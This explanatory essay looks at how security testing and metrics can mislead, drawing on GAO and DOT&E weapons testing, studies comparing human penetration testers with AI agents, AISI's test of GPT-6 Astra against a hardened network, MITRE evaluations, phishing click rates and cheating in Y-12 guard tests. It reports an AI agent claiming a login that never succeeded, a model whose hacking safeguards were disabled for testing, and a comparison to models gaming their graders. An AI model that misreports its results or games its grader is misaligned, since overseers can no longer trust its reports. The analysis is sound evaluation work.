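The restrictions make the testers' successes more worrying, though. If two people with simple tools can take over a weapon in a day, a foreign intelligence service with a year to spend can presumably do it too.

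Some programme officials nevertheless discounted the failures as unrealistic. Officials at one programme complained that the testers had received more information and access than an adversary would have. At another, they objected that the testers had asked for details of the system's design. The test organisations and the NSA replied that adversaries don't have the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra information helps testers imitate more capable attackers. The officials have a point about individual flaws, since a flaw that only an insider can reach may be less urgent than one anybody can reach. One tested system, for example, kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access. But the objection hardly applies to default passwords that anyone could look up. GAO also met officials who were confident in systems that nobody had tested, and who offered a list of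 installed safeguards as evidence.

A previous test didn't guarantee repairs either. One team returned to a system with 20 known vulnerabilities and found that the programme had corrected only one. The team used the same flaws to take control again. Programme officials said they had identified a solution but hadn't implemented it because of contractor error. Another team exploited ten flaws that earlier tests had identified. These are only two cases, and GAO gives no overall repair rate, but they mean that a history of testing is poor evidence of security unless someone checks the repairs. They also suggest that unrepaired flaws can make the next test less informative, because a team that can get in through a known flaw has less reason to look for a new one.

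GAO also describes a team that guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, a figure that resembles the work factor Saltzer and Schroeder described. GAO kept the example only to illustrate how easy the attack was. A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time it takes to break a password or get into a system is not a useful metric. A determined adversary might spend months or years attacking a weapon system, so it hardly matters whether the password lasts a few hours or a few days.

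The official's argument seems right for weapons, where the adversary is a state with a particular target. It is weaker for the retailer, because a thief who can choose among thousands of shops may well give up after an afternoon. Even for the retailer, nine seconds is the time one team took with one method, which is weak evidence of how long the next attacker would need.

### The Pentagon's record since then

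The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that oversees these tests, also judges whether they were adequate. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E judged testing adequate for 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. These figures cover all testing of a weapon, including how well it shoots and how often it breaks down, not just cyber tests. But the limitations DOT&E lists include networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testers, along with safety restrictions and unrealistic conditions on test ranges.

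DOT&E judged 6 of 12 systems survivable in fiscal 2025, meaning able to withstand the threats they would face in combat, compared with 40 of 132 (30%) over the previous nine years. The increase could easily be chance, because with only 12 systems the 95% interval around the new rate runs from about 21% to 79%. The two periods also cover different weapons. Systems fell short mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities.

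Some tests have become more realistic in ways that address GAO's criticisms. DOT&E ran six long campaigns in fiscal 2025 in which red teams used access gained in one military command to prepare attacks on others. In nine other exercises, testers tried to enter secure buildings, and at several sites they found weaknesses that would have let an intruder into the computer networks.

Navy ships also seemed to improve, reporting more incidents when red teams attacked them. DOT&E attributes this to a cyber defence team on board and to planned responses that the defenders circulate before each assessment. This may be good training, but a crew that has just received instructions for dealing with attacks may do better in an assessment than it would on an ordinary day. The European secrecy rules try to avoid this problem.

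There are also too few skilled attackers. DOT&E reported for fiscal 2022 that shortages of staff and resources limited its ability to test against red teams imitating hostile states. In its fiscal 2023 report, it asked for more red teams and described relatively simple radio attacks that had critically disrupted missions. Several officials had told GAO in 2018 that their weapons were safer than other systems because they typically had no direct internet connection, but an attacker can also get in through a radio or radar receiver. In its latest report, DOT&E still asks for more trained testers and more expertise in radio links, cloud systems and AI.

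Some systems have no result. DOT&E had too little data to evaluate how well the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a group of systems for US military cyber operations, would withstand a cyberattack. In August 2025, testers examined the security of a cloud version of the Pentagon's office software, but DOT&E had too few staff to observe them.

DOT&E has since shrunk. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) describes a newer GAO report on the reorganisation that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in May 2025, which cut the office's civilian posts from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and said an internal review had found redundant work. DOT&E staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to oversee, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching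 troops with undocumented shortcomings.

The office also removed 90 programmes from its oversight list, some because they had ended or merged with others, and others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. It is unclear how many remain, because Breaking Defense reports that the list had 173 programmes in May 2025, before the removals, while DOT&E reports 173 at the end of September.

A program that leaves the oversight list may still be tested. The Navy's Over-the-Horizon Weapon System, a ship-launched missile, left DOT&E's operational oversight in July 2025. The Navy still plans to finish operational testing of the system in fiscal 2027, but DOT&E will no longer assess whether it can survive a cyberattack.

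## How much the findings depend on the tester

Two testers with the same scope, rules and deadline can report very different flaws. Clients rarely notice, because few pay two teams to attack the same system at once. Researchers have made such comparisons with professionals, students and AI agents.

### Ten professionals on one network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten professionals $2,000 each to attack the computer science network of a large university. The network was in daily use, had about 8,000 machines and contained no planted flaws. Each tester got a student-level account, four days of access and about ten hours of working time.

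Together the ten testers found 49 distinct flaws. Each found between 3 and 13, so the best found about a quarter of the known total, and the median tester found 13%. The true shares are lower, because AI agents later broke into a server that all ten had missed on the same network.

Only two of the 49 flaws appeared on most of the ten testers' lists. Eight testers found that they could control Windows machines through a remote-access device that required no password, and six logged in to a server's management controller with the manufacturer's default username and password. These two flaws account for 14 of the 69 valid reports. The other 47 flaws account for the remaining 55, so at least 39 flaws were found by only one tester.

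On average, each of the ten found about four flaws that the other nine missed. An eleventh professional with a similar background would therefore probably have found about four new ones. By the logic of the overlap formula, so little overlap also suggests that many flaws remained.

The lists differed partly because the network was so big. The testers had ten hours for 8,000 machines, or 4.5 seconds per machine, so they had to choose where to look, and equally skilled people could have chosen differently. If two testers each spent eight days on the retailer's shop, their findings would presumably overlap more. The totals also depend on what counts as one flaw. One of the two testers with 13 findings reported outdated software on three generations of the same Dell controller as three flaws.

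Each of the ten testers found at least one critical flaw that gave system or administrator access, so any one of them would have been enough for a client who only wanted to know whether someone could break in. But even the best tester missed nearly three quarters of the known flaws, so hiring one tester would not have given a client a complete list of things to repair.

It would also have been hard to pick the best tester beforehand. One participant ran a penetration testing firm and had found critical flaws in applications with at least half a million users, but came seventh of the ten in Lin and colleagues' scoring. Time spent actively working didn't correlate with success either, and ten people are too few to establish what predicts it.

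### AI agents on the same network

Lin and colleagues also tested six existing AI agents and one of their own, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model sends out sub-agents to investigate several targets at once, and a separate component tries to reproduce each flaw before reporting it. They tested two versions of ARTEMIS, one running on OpenAI's GPT-5 and the other on a mixture of models from several companies.

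The scores below add up the severity and technical difficulty of each valid finding. Lin and colleagues deliberately rewarded difficult exploits more than ordinary testing does, so a client might rank the testers differently.

| Tester | Reports | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
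| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Three of the existing agents found nothing, because two refused the task and one stalled while still exploring the network. Codex used the same GPT-5 model as one version of ARTEMIS but stopped after less than 20 minutes. A client who knows only which model attacked the network therefore knows little about how good the test was.

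The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour and the mixed version $59. Lin and colleagues estimated that a professional costs $60 an hour, based on an average US salary. These figures are rough and understate both costs, because a testing firm charges more than it pays its employees and a researcher had to watch the agents the whole time.

Someone also had to check the testers' reports. Only two of the professionals' 71 reports didn't count, one of them a duplicate, compared with seven of the 22 from ARTEMIS. In one case, ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in with a default password because the server returned a success code, but the server had only sent it back to the login page.

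ARTEMIS worked through typed commands and struggled with graphical interfaces, so it missed the Windows machines that eight of the professionals had found. Typed commands gave it an advantage on one server, whose management page used encryption so old that modern browsers would not load it. The professionals gave up, but both versions of ARTEMIS used a command-line tool that could still fetch the page, and they broke in.

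In a follow-up, Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. This suggests that it mostly had trouble recognising where to look and could carry out the attacks once it knew. These were 2025 models, so the ranking is out of date, and current agents would probably do much better. The network's defenders knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked, so neither the human testers nor the agents had to hide.

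### What students and staged targets can show

Testers also use different techniques. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) compared four of them on OpenMRS, a medical records system with nearly four million lines of code. In systematic penetration testing, people write test cases and then carry them out. In exploratory testing, they make up attacks as they go, based on what they know. The other two use automated tools, one to scan the source code for suspicious patterns and the other to attack the running program.

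The source code scanners found the most flaws, and exploratory testing found more severe ones. Each technique found flaws that the other three missed. Elder and colleagues report that Austin and Williams had reached the same conclusion about a decade earlier on smaller medical systems. In that earlier study, however, automated tools found more flaws per hour, while on OpenMRS the manual techniques did as well or better. Together, the results support combining techniques fairly well, at least for medical software, but they don't clearly show which technique is fastest.

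Much of the OpenMRS data came from students on a graduate security course, with twelve students trying each technique. In *Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning*, Elder (2021) reports that exploratory testing found the most flaws per hour but also varied the most between individuals. It makes sense that the choice of tester matters more when there is no written plan to follow. However, the students did exploratory testing at the end of the course, and several thought it helped that they knew OpenMRS and security better by then, so some of the technique's lead may be due to practice.

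The retailer can't use how much these students found per hour to predict what two professionals would find. Students are more useful for comparing techniques, because a scanner misses the same kinds of vulnerability whoever runs it. Researchers can also afford to assign a dozen students to each technique, while few companies would pay for that many professionals.

A researcher who builds the target and plants the flaws knows what each tester missed. For *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) built a server with three weak services and had four AI models attack it 100 times each. One service had a flaw that let attackers send their own commands to its database, another had the password "password123", and the third let anyone read a file of login details.

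Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three services in 85 of its 100 runs. Qwen2.5-coder, a smaller model that Erdem ran locally, did so in 25. In 52 runs it marked the attack complete too early, usually after breaking into one or two services. It exploited the database flaw in 44 runs, so a single run would have a 56% chance of missing that flaw. Five runs would lower that chance to about 6% if the runs are independent. Erdem notes that earlier studies typically ran each model between one and ten times.

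A human tester can't repeat a test in this way, because a professional who has seen a network can't forget it. The ten testers in Lin and colleagues' study each made one attempt, so some of the spread from 3 to 13 findings may be due to luck.

Even with 100 runs per model, Erdem's ranking is unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in all 61 runs that weren't interrupted, but an overload at the company cut short the other 39. Erdem at first mistook these interruptions for refusals to attack. Erdem's program also left one of Claude's settings at its default, which made its answers more random than the other models'. The instructions listed the tools to use and the order of the phases, and the program pushed any model that got stuck towards the next phase. Because the models had this help and only simple flaws to exploit, their success rates don't carry over to a real company. Results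 would probably still vary between runs there, and if anything I would expect them to vary more on a harder target.

### Keeping the same testers or changing them

Companies that run bug bounty programmes pay anyone who reports a valid flaw, so their records show what happens when many people search the same target for a long time. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website that connects companies with such hunters. Within one programme, the frequency of a hunter's $k$-th find fell roughly as

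$$P_k \propto k^{-1.85}$$

A tenth find was therefore about 72% less common than a fifth. Total rewards grew with each find, but too slowly to make up for this, so the expected payoff fell by about 27% between the fifth find and the tenth. When Maillart and colleagues counted each hunter's finds across all programmes, the exponent was only −1.05, and a tenth find was about half as common as a fifth. Hunters who moved between targets evidently kept finding flaws, which suggests that they had run out of ideas for one target rather than reached the limit of their ability.

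The number of flaws reported to a programme grew in proportion to the number of hunters raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many hunters received about 2.1 times as many. Maillart and colleagues conclude that hunters complement each other because each brings different skills and ways of thinking. They advise companies to focus on recruiting newcomers rather than keeping hunters who have already done well.

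These correlations have other possible explanations. A popular company may attract more hunters and also have more software to attack. Maillart and colleagues had no record of the hours hunters spent, and hunters can leave at any time, unlike a tester under contract, who has to keep looking. Each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about one fewer report at each existing programme, so some hunters who never made a tenth find had probably just gone elsewhere.

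No published study seems to compare clients who change testing firms with clients who keep the same one, so even the European rule on external testers rests more on plausible reasoning than on data. A client could make a small comparison of its own by hiring its old firm and a new one to test the same system at the same time, for the same number of hours, and comparing their findings before repairing anything.

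Familiarity has benefits. The professional who came first in Lin and colleagues' comparison had explored the network from outside before the official start, and Lin and colleagues credit this with speeding up the later work. Elder also summarises interviews by Votipka and colleagues, in which hackers and in-house testers said that a good relationship between the person who finds a flaw and the person who fixes it helps get it fixed properly. A new firm has to build that relationship again. The interviews also suggested that teams with varied experience get better results.

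Whether a return visit helps depends on why the tester missed something the first time. One of the professionals noticed a directory server and made a note to investigate it later but never did, although other testers reported it as vulnerable. With another week, the same person might well have caught it. A return visit is less likely to help with the server that had outdated encryption. All ten failed to find a way in, and people who give up when a browser won't load a page will probably do so again next year.

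The retailer, which hires two testers at a time, could therefore keep one and replace the other each year. The newcomer should get the architecture diagrams at the start but see last year's findings only after finishing their own list. Otherwise they may just look where the previous testers looked.

### When a stronger attacker arrives

A pass can also go out of date without any change to the system, because attackers improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to measure how well models can hack. It did not deliberately leave a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but two later OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run without human help.

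*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model won all 12 of its runs. By the same reasoning as the bound on failed attacks, this implies with 95% confidence that its success rate under these conditions is above about 78%. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer". The five hours in both headlines is presumably the time of the fastest run, because the median was 15.4 hours.

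Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the network belonged to a fictional research company and had separate zones for office work, administration and research. Its safeguards included encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that monitored individual machines for attacks, and a dedicated computer for administrators. The models started with a connection to the network but no login for its Windows systems, and had to recover the scrambled password of the research zone's main administrator. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

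Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a real company:

- AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards against hacking.
- No person or AI system responded to the attacks.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pretend to be inside the network and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

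The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services, so it didn't resemble most companies' systems. But AISI thought bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

Another evaluator, Irregular, got a less alarming result for one of the same models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets but did not successfully attack any fully hardened ones. Irregular may have set a higher standard for "hardened", or the router mistake may explain AISI's different result. Irregular also found almost no improvement in avoiding detection, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Zero Energy had no defenders watching for intruders, so AISI's result probably overstates how much more dangerous the newer models are to a company with alert security staff.

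Even so, a company that had tested a network like this with GPT-5.6 Sol would have had a clean result, and the later models could then have broken in without any change to the network's settings. In April 2026, a model had only just become the first to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network, and by December two models had beaten the hardened one. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The payment card rules require a new test after a significant change to a company's own systems, but not after the release of a stronger attacker. A useful report would therefore state the attacker, its budget, the number of runs and the date. Attacker strength matters in the same way when developers audit AI graders.

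## How security teams test the measure itself

The retailer's directors will probably never read a whole penetration test report, but each month they see a page of numbers, such as the share of known attack techniques the company can detect, or the share of employees who clicked on a fake phishing email, which imitates a criminal's attempt to trick people into revealing a password. Either number can improve without the company becoming any harder to rob.

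A security team can check a security metric by running known attacks and counting the alerts, making the test harder or easier, trying to improve the number without improving security, or comparing the result with a prediction made by other means.

### Running known attacks and counting the alerts

Most claims about detection refer to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' methods kept by MITRE, a US non-profit. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, by Virkud, Inam and colleagues, studies a version with 191 techniques, such as deleting logs to hide a break-in. Companies that sell detection software label each detection rule with the techniques it should catch, and a technique counts as covered if at least one rule has its label. In a 2020 survey cited in the paper, 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their security products worked.

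The three commercial products in the study covered between 48% and 55% of the techniques. Two of them also had risk scores for their rules. When Virkud and colleagues left out the low-risk and medium-risk rules, which busy staff are less likely to look at, coverage by these two products fell to about 25%. Vendors also often labelled rules for the same piece of malware with different techniques, so two products with equal coverage may catch different attacks. Full coverage isn't a sensible goal, because some techniques, such as studying the staff on social media, leave no trace on a company's machines.

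Coverage therefore shows only that someone has written a rule. To find out whether the rule works, testers have to use the technique and see whether it raises an alert. One of the rules in the study looks for a particular Windows tool clearing the logs. A tester could clear them once with that tool and once with a different program. If only the first attempt raises an alert, the rule detects only one way of clearing logs, but the vendor can still count the whole technique as covered.

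Automated tools can run hundreds of such attacks every night, a practice called attack simulation. Red-team attackers and blue-team defenders can also work through the attacks together in a "purple team" exercise. The attackers announce each technique before they use it, and the defenders check what appears on their screens. If an alert is missing, the defenders fix the detection rule and the attackers try again.

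Suppose the retailer's vendor claims to cover 40 techniques that thieves commonly use. The attackers run all 40. The software logs 34 of them and raises an alert for 18, and the night staff open 10 of the alerts. The company's coverage is 100% if it counts the techniques the vendor claims to cover, 85% if it counts those logged, 45% if it counts those that raised an alert, and 25% if it counts those whose alerts were opened, which is the figure thieves would care about most.

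The team should also count the alerts on an ordinary day without attacks, because software that raised an alert for everything would score 100%. The weapon system that GAO described, whose intrusion alarm was always red, would have passed any test that only checked for alerts during an attack.

Known attacks suit this purpose because the testers know what the defenders should have seen. Researchers can test AI auditors in a similar way, by planting flaws for them to find. But the result applies only to the attacks on the list and, in a joint exercise, only to defenders who are expecting an attack.

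### MITRE's product tests

MITRE also tests commercial security products and publishes the results. Its staff imitate a real hacking group and record how each vendor's product responds to each step. The product may record nothing, keep a raw record without raising an alarm, or raise an alarm with more or less explanation of what the attacker is doing. MITRE has also noted when an alarm came late or appeared only after the vendor changed the settings during the test. It doesn't rank the vendors, so they can calculate their own scores.

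In *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) checked CrowdStrike's claim of 100% detection across all 20 steps of an evaluation. Those steps consisted of 174 smaller ones. CrowdStrike's product missed 22 of these completely and raised no alarm for another 88, so it raised an alarm for 64, or 37%. The 100% figure presumably counts a step as detected if the product recorded any part of it. Shen and colleagues found similar discrepancies for other vendors.

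The 37% isn't a fair summary either. Many small steps look like ordinary office work, and a single early alarm may be enough to prompt an investigation. A percentage also gives every step the same weight, while Shen and colleagues argue that it matters which steps a product misses. In one imitated attack, a standard Windows program loaded a malicious file that carried out the later steps. A product that missed this would have trouble connecting those steps to the original break-in. In the same attack, Microsoft Word loaded a different malicious file, and missing that would not have broken the connection.

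Vendors can also prepare their products for the test. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) quotes Forrester analyst Allie Mellen, who distrusts all claims of 100% scores. Mellen thinks vendors get such scores by showing only the favourable results, turning on settings that no real company could tolerate, or treating the evaluation as a competition. Palo Alto Networks (2025) stated that its product had identified 100% of techniques in the previous two evaluations without delays or configuration changes. That rules out adjustments during the test, but the vendor could still have chosen unrealistic settings beforehand.

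The same statement announced that Palo Alto Networks would skip the 2025 evaluation. Microsoft and SentinelOne withdrew too, and all three said they wanted to focus on developing their products. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, agreed that taking part requires a lot of work. He also conceded that MITRE may have made the test too hard that year, and that it had neglected a forum where vendors used to discuss the test's goals. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, called the evaluations "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily for good publicity.

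A product manager at another vendor pointed out that MITRE started recording the number of alerts in 2024. This change seems to improve the measure, because it would make it harder to score well with very sensitive settings, but it may also have made the evaluation less attractive to vendors. Nobody outside the three companies knows whether it affected their decisions.

The number of participating vendors fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). Several of the 11 again advertised scores of 100% in particular categories. Because vendors volunteer, a buyer can't tell whether an absent vendor was busy or expected to do badly.

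Some security vendors, including Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, have joined a new test by SE Labs, a British company. SE Labs follows each attack to its end and records whether the product stopped it before serious harm or only detected it. Analysts from the research firms Forrester and Gartner are to check the evidence before SE Labs publishes the results, which it expects to do in January 2027.

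Even a vendor that takes part in MITRE's evaluations every year can't use them to show that its product is improving. MITRE imitates different attackers each time and has repeatedly changed its scoring, and Clancy warns against comparing one year with another. If a score rises from 80% to 90%, the product may be better or the attack may have been easier to detect.

### Making the test harder or easier

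Phishing tests have the same problem. Many companies send their own employees fake phishing emails, count how many click the link, and report a falling click rate as proof that training works. But the rate also falls if the security team sends emails that are easier to spot.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues measured how much the choice of email affects click rates. They analysed eight monthly rounds of fake emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health in 2023. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Click rates also varied widely between emails on similar subjects, since only 7.6% clicked on one about enrolling for benefits. A company that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in December could report that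 clicks had fallen by 94%, even if nobody had learned anything.

The study separated the effect of training from the effect of the emails by assigning people at random to five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about the email that had just fooled them. The fifth group, the control, saw only an error message. The study also split each group at random into four tracks that received the emails in different orders. Trained and untrained people received the same email in the same month, so an email that was easy to spot would lower the click rate for both.

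On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Ho and colleagues found this difference statistically significant, but it is much smaller than the 29-point gap between the easiest and hardest emails. For the vacation email, the control group's click rate was 31.0% and the trained groups' rates ranged from 29.9% to 32.0%. For the password email, the control group clicked less often than three of the four trained groups.

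Technical errors can also distort the click rate. In two of the early months, Microsoft's security software opened some of the links to check them, and the system recorded these visits as clicks. In two other months, the spam filter caught nearly all the fake emails sent to one part of the control group, so those people would have appeared to resist them perfectly. Ho and colleagues removed the affected data. A company that looks only at its monthly click rate might never notice either problem.

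The time period also matters. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, but after eight months 56% had clicked at least once. An attacker who can keep writing to the same people needs only one of them to click, so the second figure is closer to what the company should worry about.

Few companies will run a trial with five groups, but the rest can at least rate how hard their test emails are to spot. The US standards agency NIST has developed the Phish Scale for this. Raters look for cues that an email is fake, such as spelling mistakes or a suspicious link, and judge how well its story fits the recipients' normal work. An email with few cues and a plausible story is rated hard to spot.

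Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested the NIST Phish Scale, which rates how hard a phishing email is to spot, on 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. Each employee received one of 19 fake emails, which members of the company's security staff had rated in advance. The click rate was 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. Training made no significant difference, though the untrained group had only 462 people.

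With these rates, a company that sent half easy and half hard emails one year would report 11.0%. If it sent only easy ones the next year, it would report 7.0%, a fall of more than a third. Reporting the two kinds separately would show that the change in emails caused the fall, because the rate for easy emails would be 7.0% in both years.

The scale is only a rough correction. Click rates for individual emails at UC San Diego Health ranged from 2% to 31%, a much wider range than that of the three average rates in Rozema and Davis's study. Emails with the same rating could therefore still have very different click rates. A company could get a better comparison by sending the same email each year to randomly chosen employees who have not seen it.

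A company might also do better to measure whether an employee reports a fake email before anyone clicks, which would give the security team a chance to warn everyone else. Rozema and Davis found that this happened for 9 of the 17 emails that drew both clicks and reports.

### Trying to improve the number without improving security

Before the directors tie anyone's bonus to a security metric, they could ask an employee who knows the systems to spend a few days improving the metric as easily as possible without making the company any safer. The employee would be doing deliberately what an AI model can learn to do in training, which is to raise the score its grader gives without getting better at the task.

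Detection coverage would be easy to inflate. MITRE suggests monitoring for suspicious traffic to detect attackers who study a company's website before a break-in. Virkud and colleagues consider this ineffective because it can produce so many false alarms. An employee could still write a rule for this traffic, label it with the technique and mute its alerts. The company's coverage would go up even though nobody would see the alerts.

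The results of security tests are just as easy to improve. *SMotW #80*, a post in a blog series about security metrics, points out that when managers put pressure on the departments that fail most often, those departments can respond by lowering the security criteria or testing less thoroughly. Counting the problems testers find doesn't help much, because a rising count may mean worse software or better testers.

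The employee's report to the directors might look like this:

| Number | Cheap way to improve it | How to prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing click rate | Send more obvious emails | Compare only emails of similar difficulty |
| Detection coverage | Add rules and mute their alerts | Count a technique only if someone opened an alert during a simulated attack |
| Number of findings | Pay for fewer days of testing | Report the testing days next to the findings |
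| Share of systems that pass | Leave out the weakest system | Fix the list of systems at the start of the year |

Michel saw clients use the last trick in the table, narrowing the scope, to gain accreditation. Rozema and Davis warn about the first trick, saying that a company with a target click rate of around 2% may reach it with easy-to-spot emails that look nothing like a sophisticated attack. At UC San Diego Health, two of the ten emails had average click rates below 2%, so a manager there could have met such a target by choosing only those two.

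The directors can then tighten the definitions and have the employee try again. If the employee finds no further trick, a department head with a bonus at stake may still find one. If the employee succeeds, the directors know that the number can rise without any gain in security, but not that anyone has cheated.

### Y-12 and the four mock attacks

Sometimes a result is so good that it reveals a problem with the test. The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes nuclear weapon parts and stores enriched uranium for the US Department of Energy (DOE). Its guards practise against colleagues who play terrorists. Everyone wears laser equipment that registers hits, and anyone who takes a simulated fatal hit must drop out. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a live test cost between $50,000 and $85,000. The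 site therefore simulated most attacks on a computer and staged only a few to check the simulation.

On 26 June 2003, the guards faced four mock attacks. The computer had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four. DOE's site manager suspected that something had compromised the test, began an inquiry and asked the inspector general for help.

The manager could have chosen a more flattering explanation, such as that the guards had improved or been lucky. Suppose guards facing a predicted decisive loss still win one time in ten. They would win both battles about once in a hundred tests, if the two are independent. The simulation might also have been wrong. If it underestimated how quickly guards could reach the building, for example, that one error would have made both predictions too pessimistic. The mismatch couldn't show which explanation was right, but it was a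 good reason to ask what had happened before the test.

The inspectors found that two of the participating guards had watched computer simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions or their instructions to others. But when the inspectors watched the simulations, they saw that certain events would reveal which attack was starting, although the order was supposed to be secret. An expert on the software at Sandia National Laboratories also said that watching the simulations would give away too much. A senior official at Wackenhut, the company that employed the guards, conceded only that someone might have mishandled information. The DOE Office of Inspector General concluded that the results were tainted and that nobody should rely on them, but it did not establish that the guards would have lost without seeing the simulations.

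The simulations that provided the independent prediction had therefore also given the guards the answers in advance. A prediction can serve as a check only if the people being tested don't see it and it differs from the result that cheating would produce. The two guards had watched all four simulations, but the two battles that the computer predicted they would win gave the manager no reason for suspicion.

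### What the guards alleged

The inspectors went on to interview more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described cheating at Oak Ridge that went back to the mid-1980s, long before Wackenhut took over in January 2000. They alleged that:

- managers told guards which building and wall the attackers would target, and whether to expect a diversion;
- a guard followed the mock attackers while they toured the site to prepare;
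- defenders placed trucks in useful positions beforehand, so that they could shoot from behind them;
- managers replaced poorly prepared guards with better ones and kept six or seven extra armed guards on standby;
- guards disabled their laser equipment by removing the batteries, putting them in backwards, or covering the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline.

None of the witnesses had documents, and the inspectors found none that supported or refuted the allegations. The inspectors still considered the testimony credible because the witnesses had held jobs in which they could have known what they testified to.

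Two Wackenhut employees named by witnesses denied passing on secret information. They said Wackenhut trained its guards to defend the most vulnerable parts of the site, which the tests also attacked, so a guard who didn't know about this policy might suspect a leak. That is a reasonable explanation for training that matched the target, but it would not explain why managers, according to witnesses, told guards the exact number of attackers about three weeks before an exercise in late 2000 or early 2001.

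Two of the allegations had some support from the company's side. The inspectors learned that a Wackenhut official had admitted to DOE that standby guards had taken part in past tests, though the company had since introduced a procedure to prevent this. One of the two accused employees also knew that guards had tampered with laser equipment years earlier, and said that corrective action had followed when someone was caught. New laser equipment, which the site bought in 2000, collected enough data to reconstruct each participant's actions and reveal some kinds of tampering. Such a reconstruction might have settled more, but nobody had done one for the two tests that the inspectors reviewed.

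Wackenhut also helped plan the details of tests in which its own guards took part. DOE paid the company a performance fee, which it could receive in full only if it complied with all DOE regulations. The DOE Office of Inspector General recommended considering its findings when setting the fee, and reconsidering whether one contractor should both plan the tests and defend the site in them. The fee gave Wackenhut a reason to want good results, but the inspectors did not show that it depended on winning mock battles or that anyone had cheated to earn it. The Center for Public Integrity's *Cheating on Energy Department guard force tests was widespread* (2012) later described the guards' earlier results as "impressive but faked", which treats years of alleged cheating as fact.

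A single documented leak is enough to refute the claim that secrecy rules kept the guards from learning about the attacks. It can't show how often guards see a test beforehand, at Y-12 or anywhere else, because the inspectors investigated this test for its suspicious result. To estimate how common leaks are, they would have had to investigate tests chosen at random, including those in which the guards did about as well as expected.

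### The break-in and the leaked exam

On 28 July 2012, three anti-nuclear protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at Y-12 and reached the building that holds the uranium. They defaced it with spray paint and blood, Security Magazine reported. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that the alarms went off and the guards knew immediately, but nobody promptly went to look. One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another, who was operating a camera that showed the protesters, did not notice them. When the protesters hammered on the wall, guards assumed they were maintenance workers.

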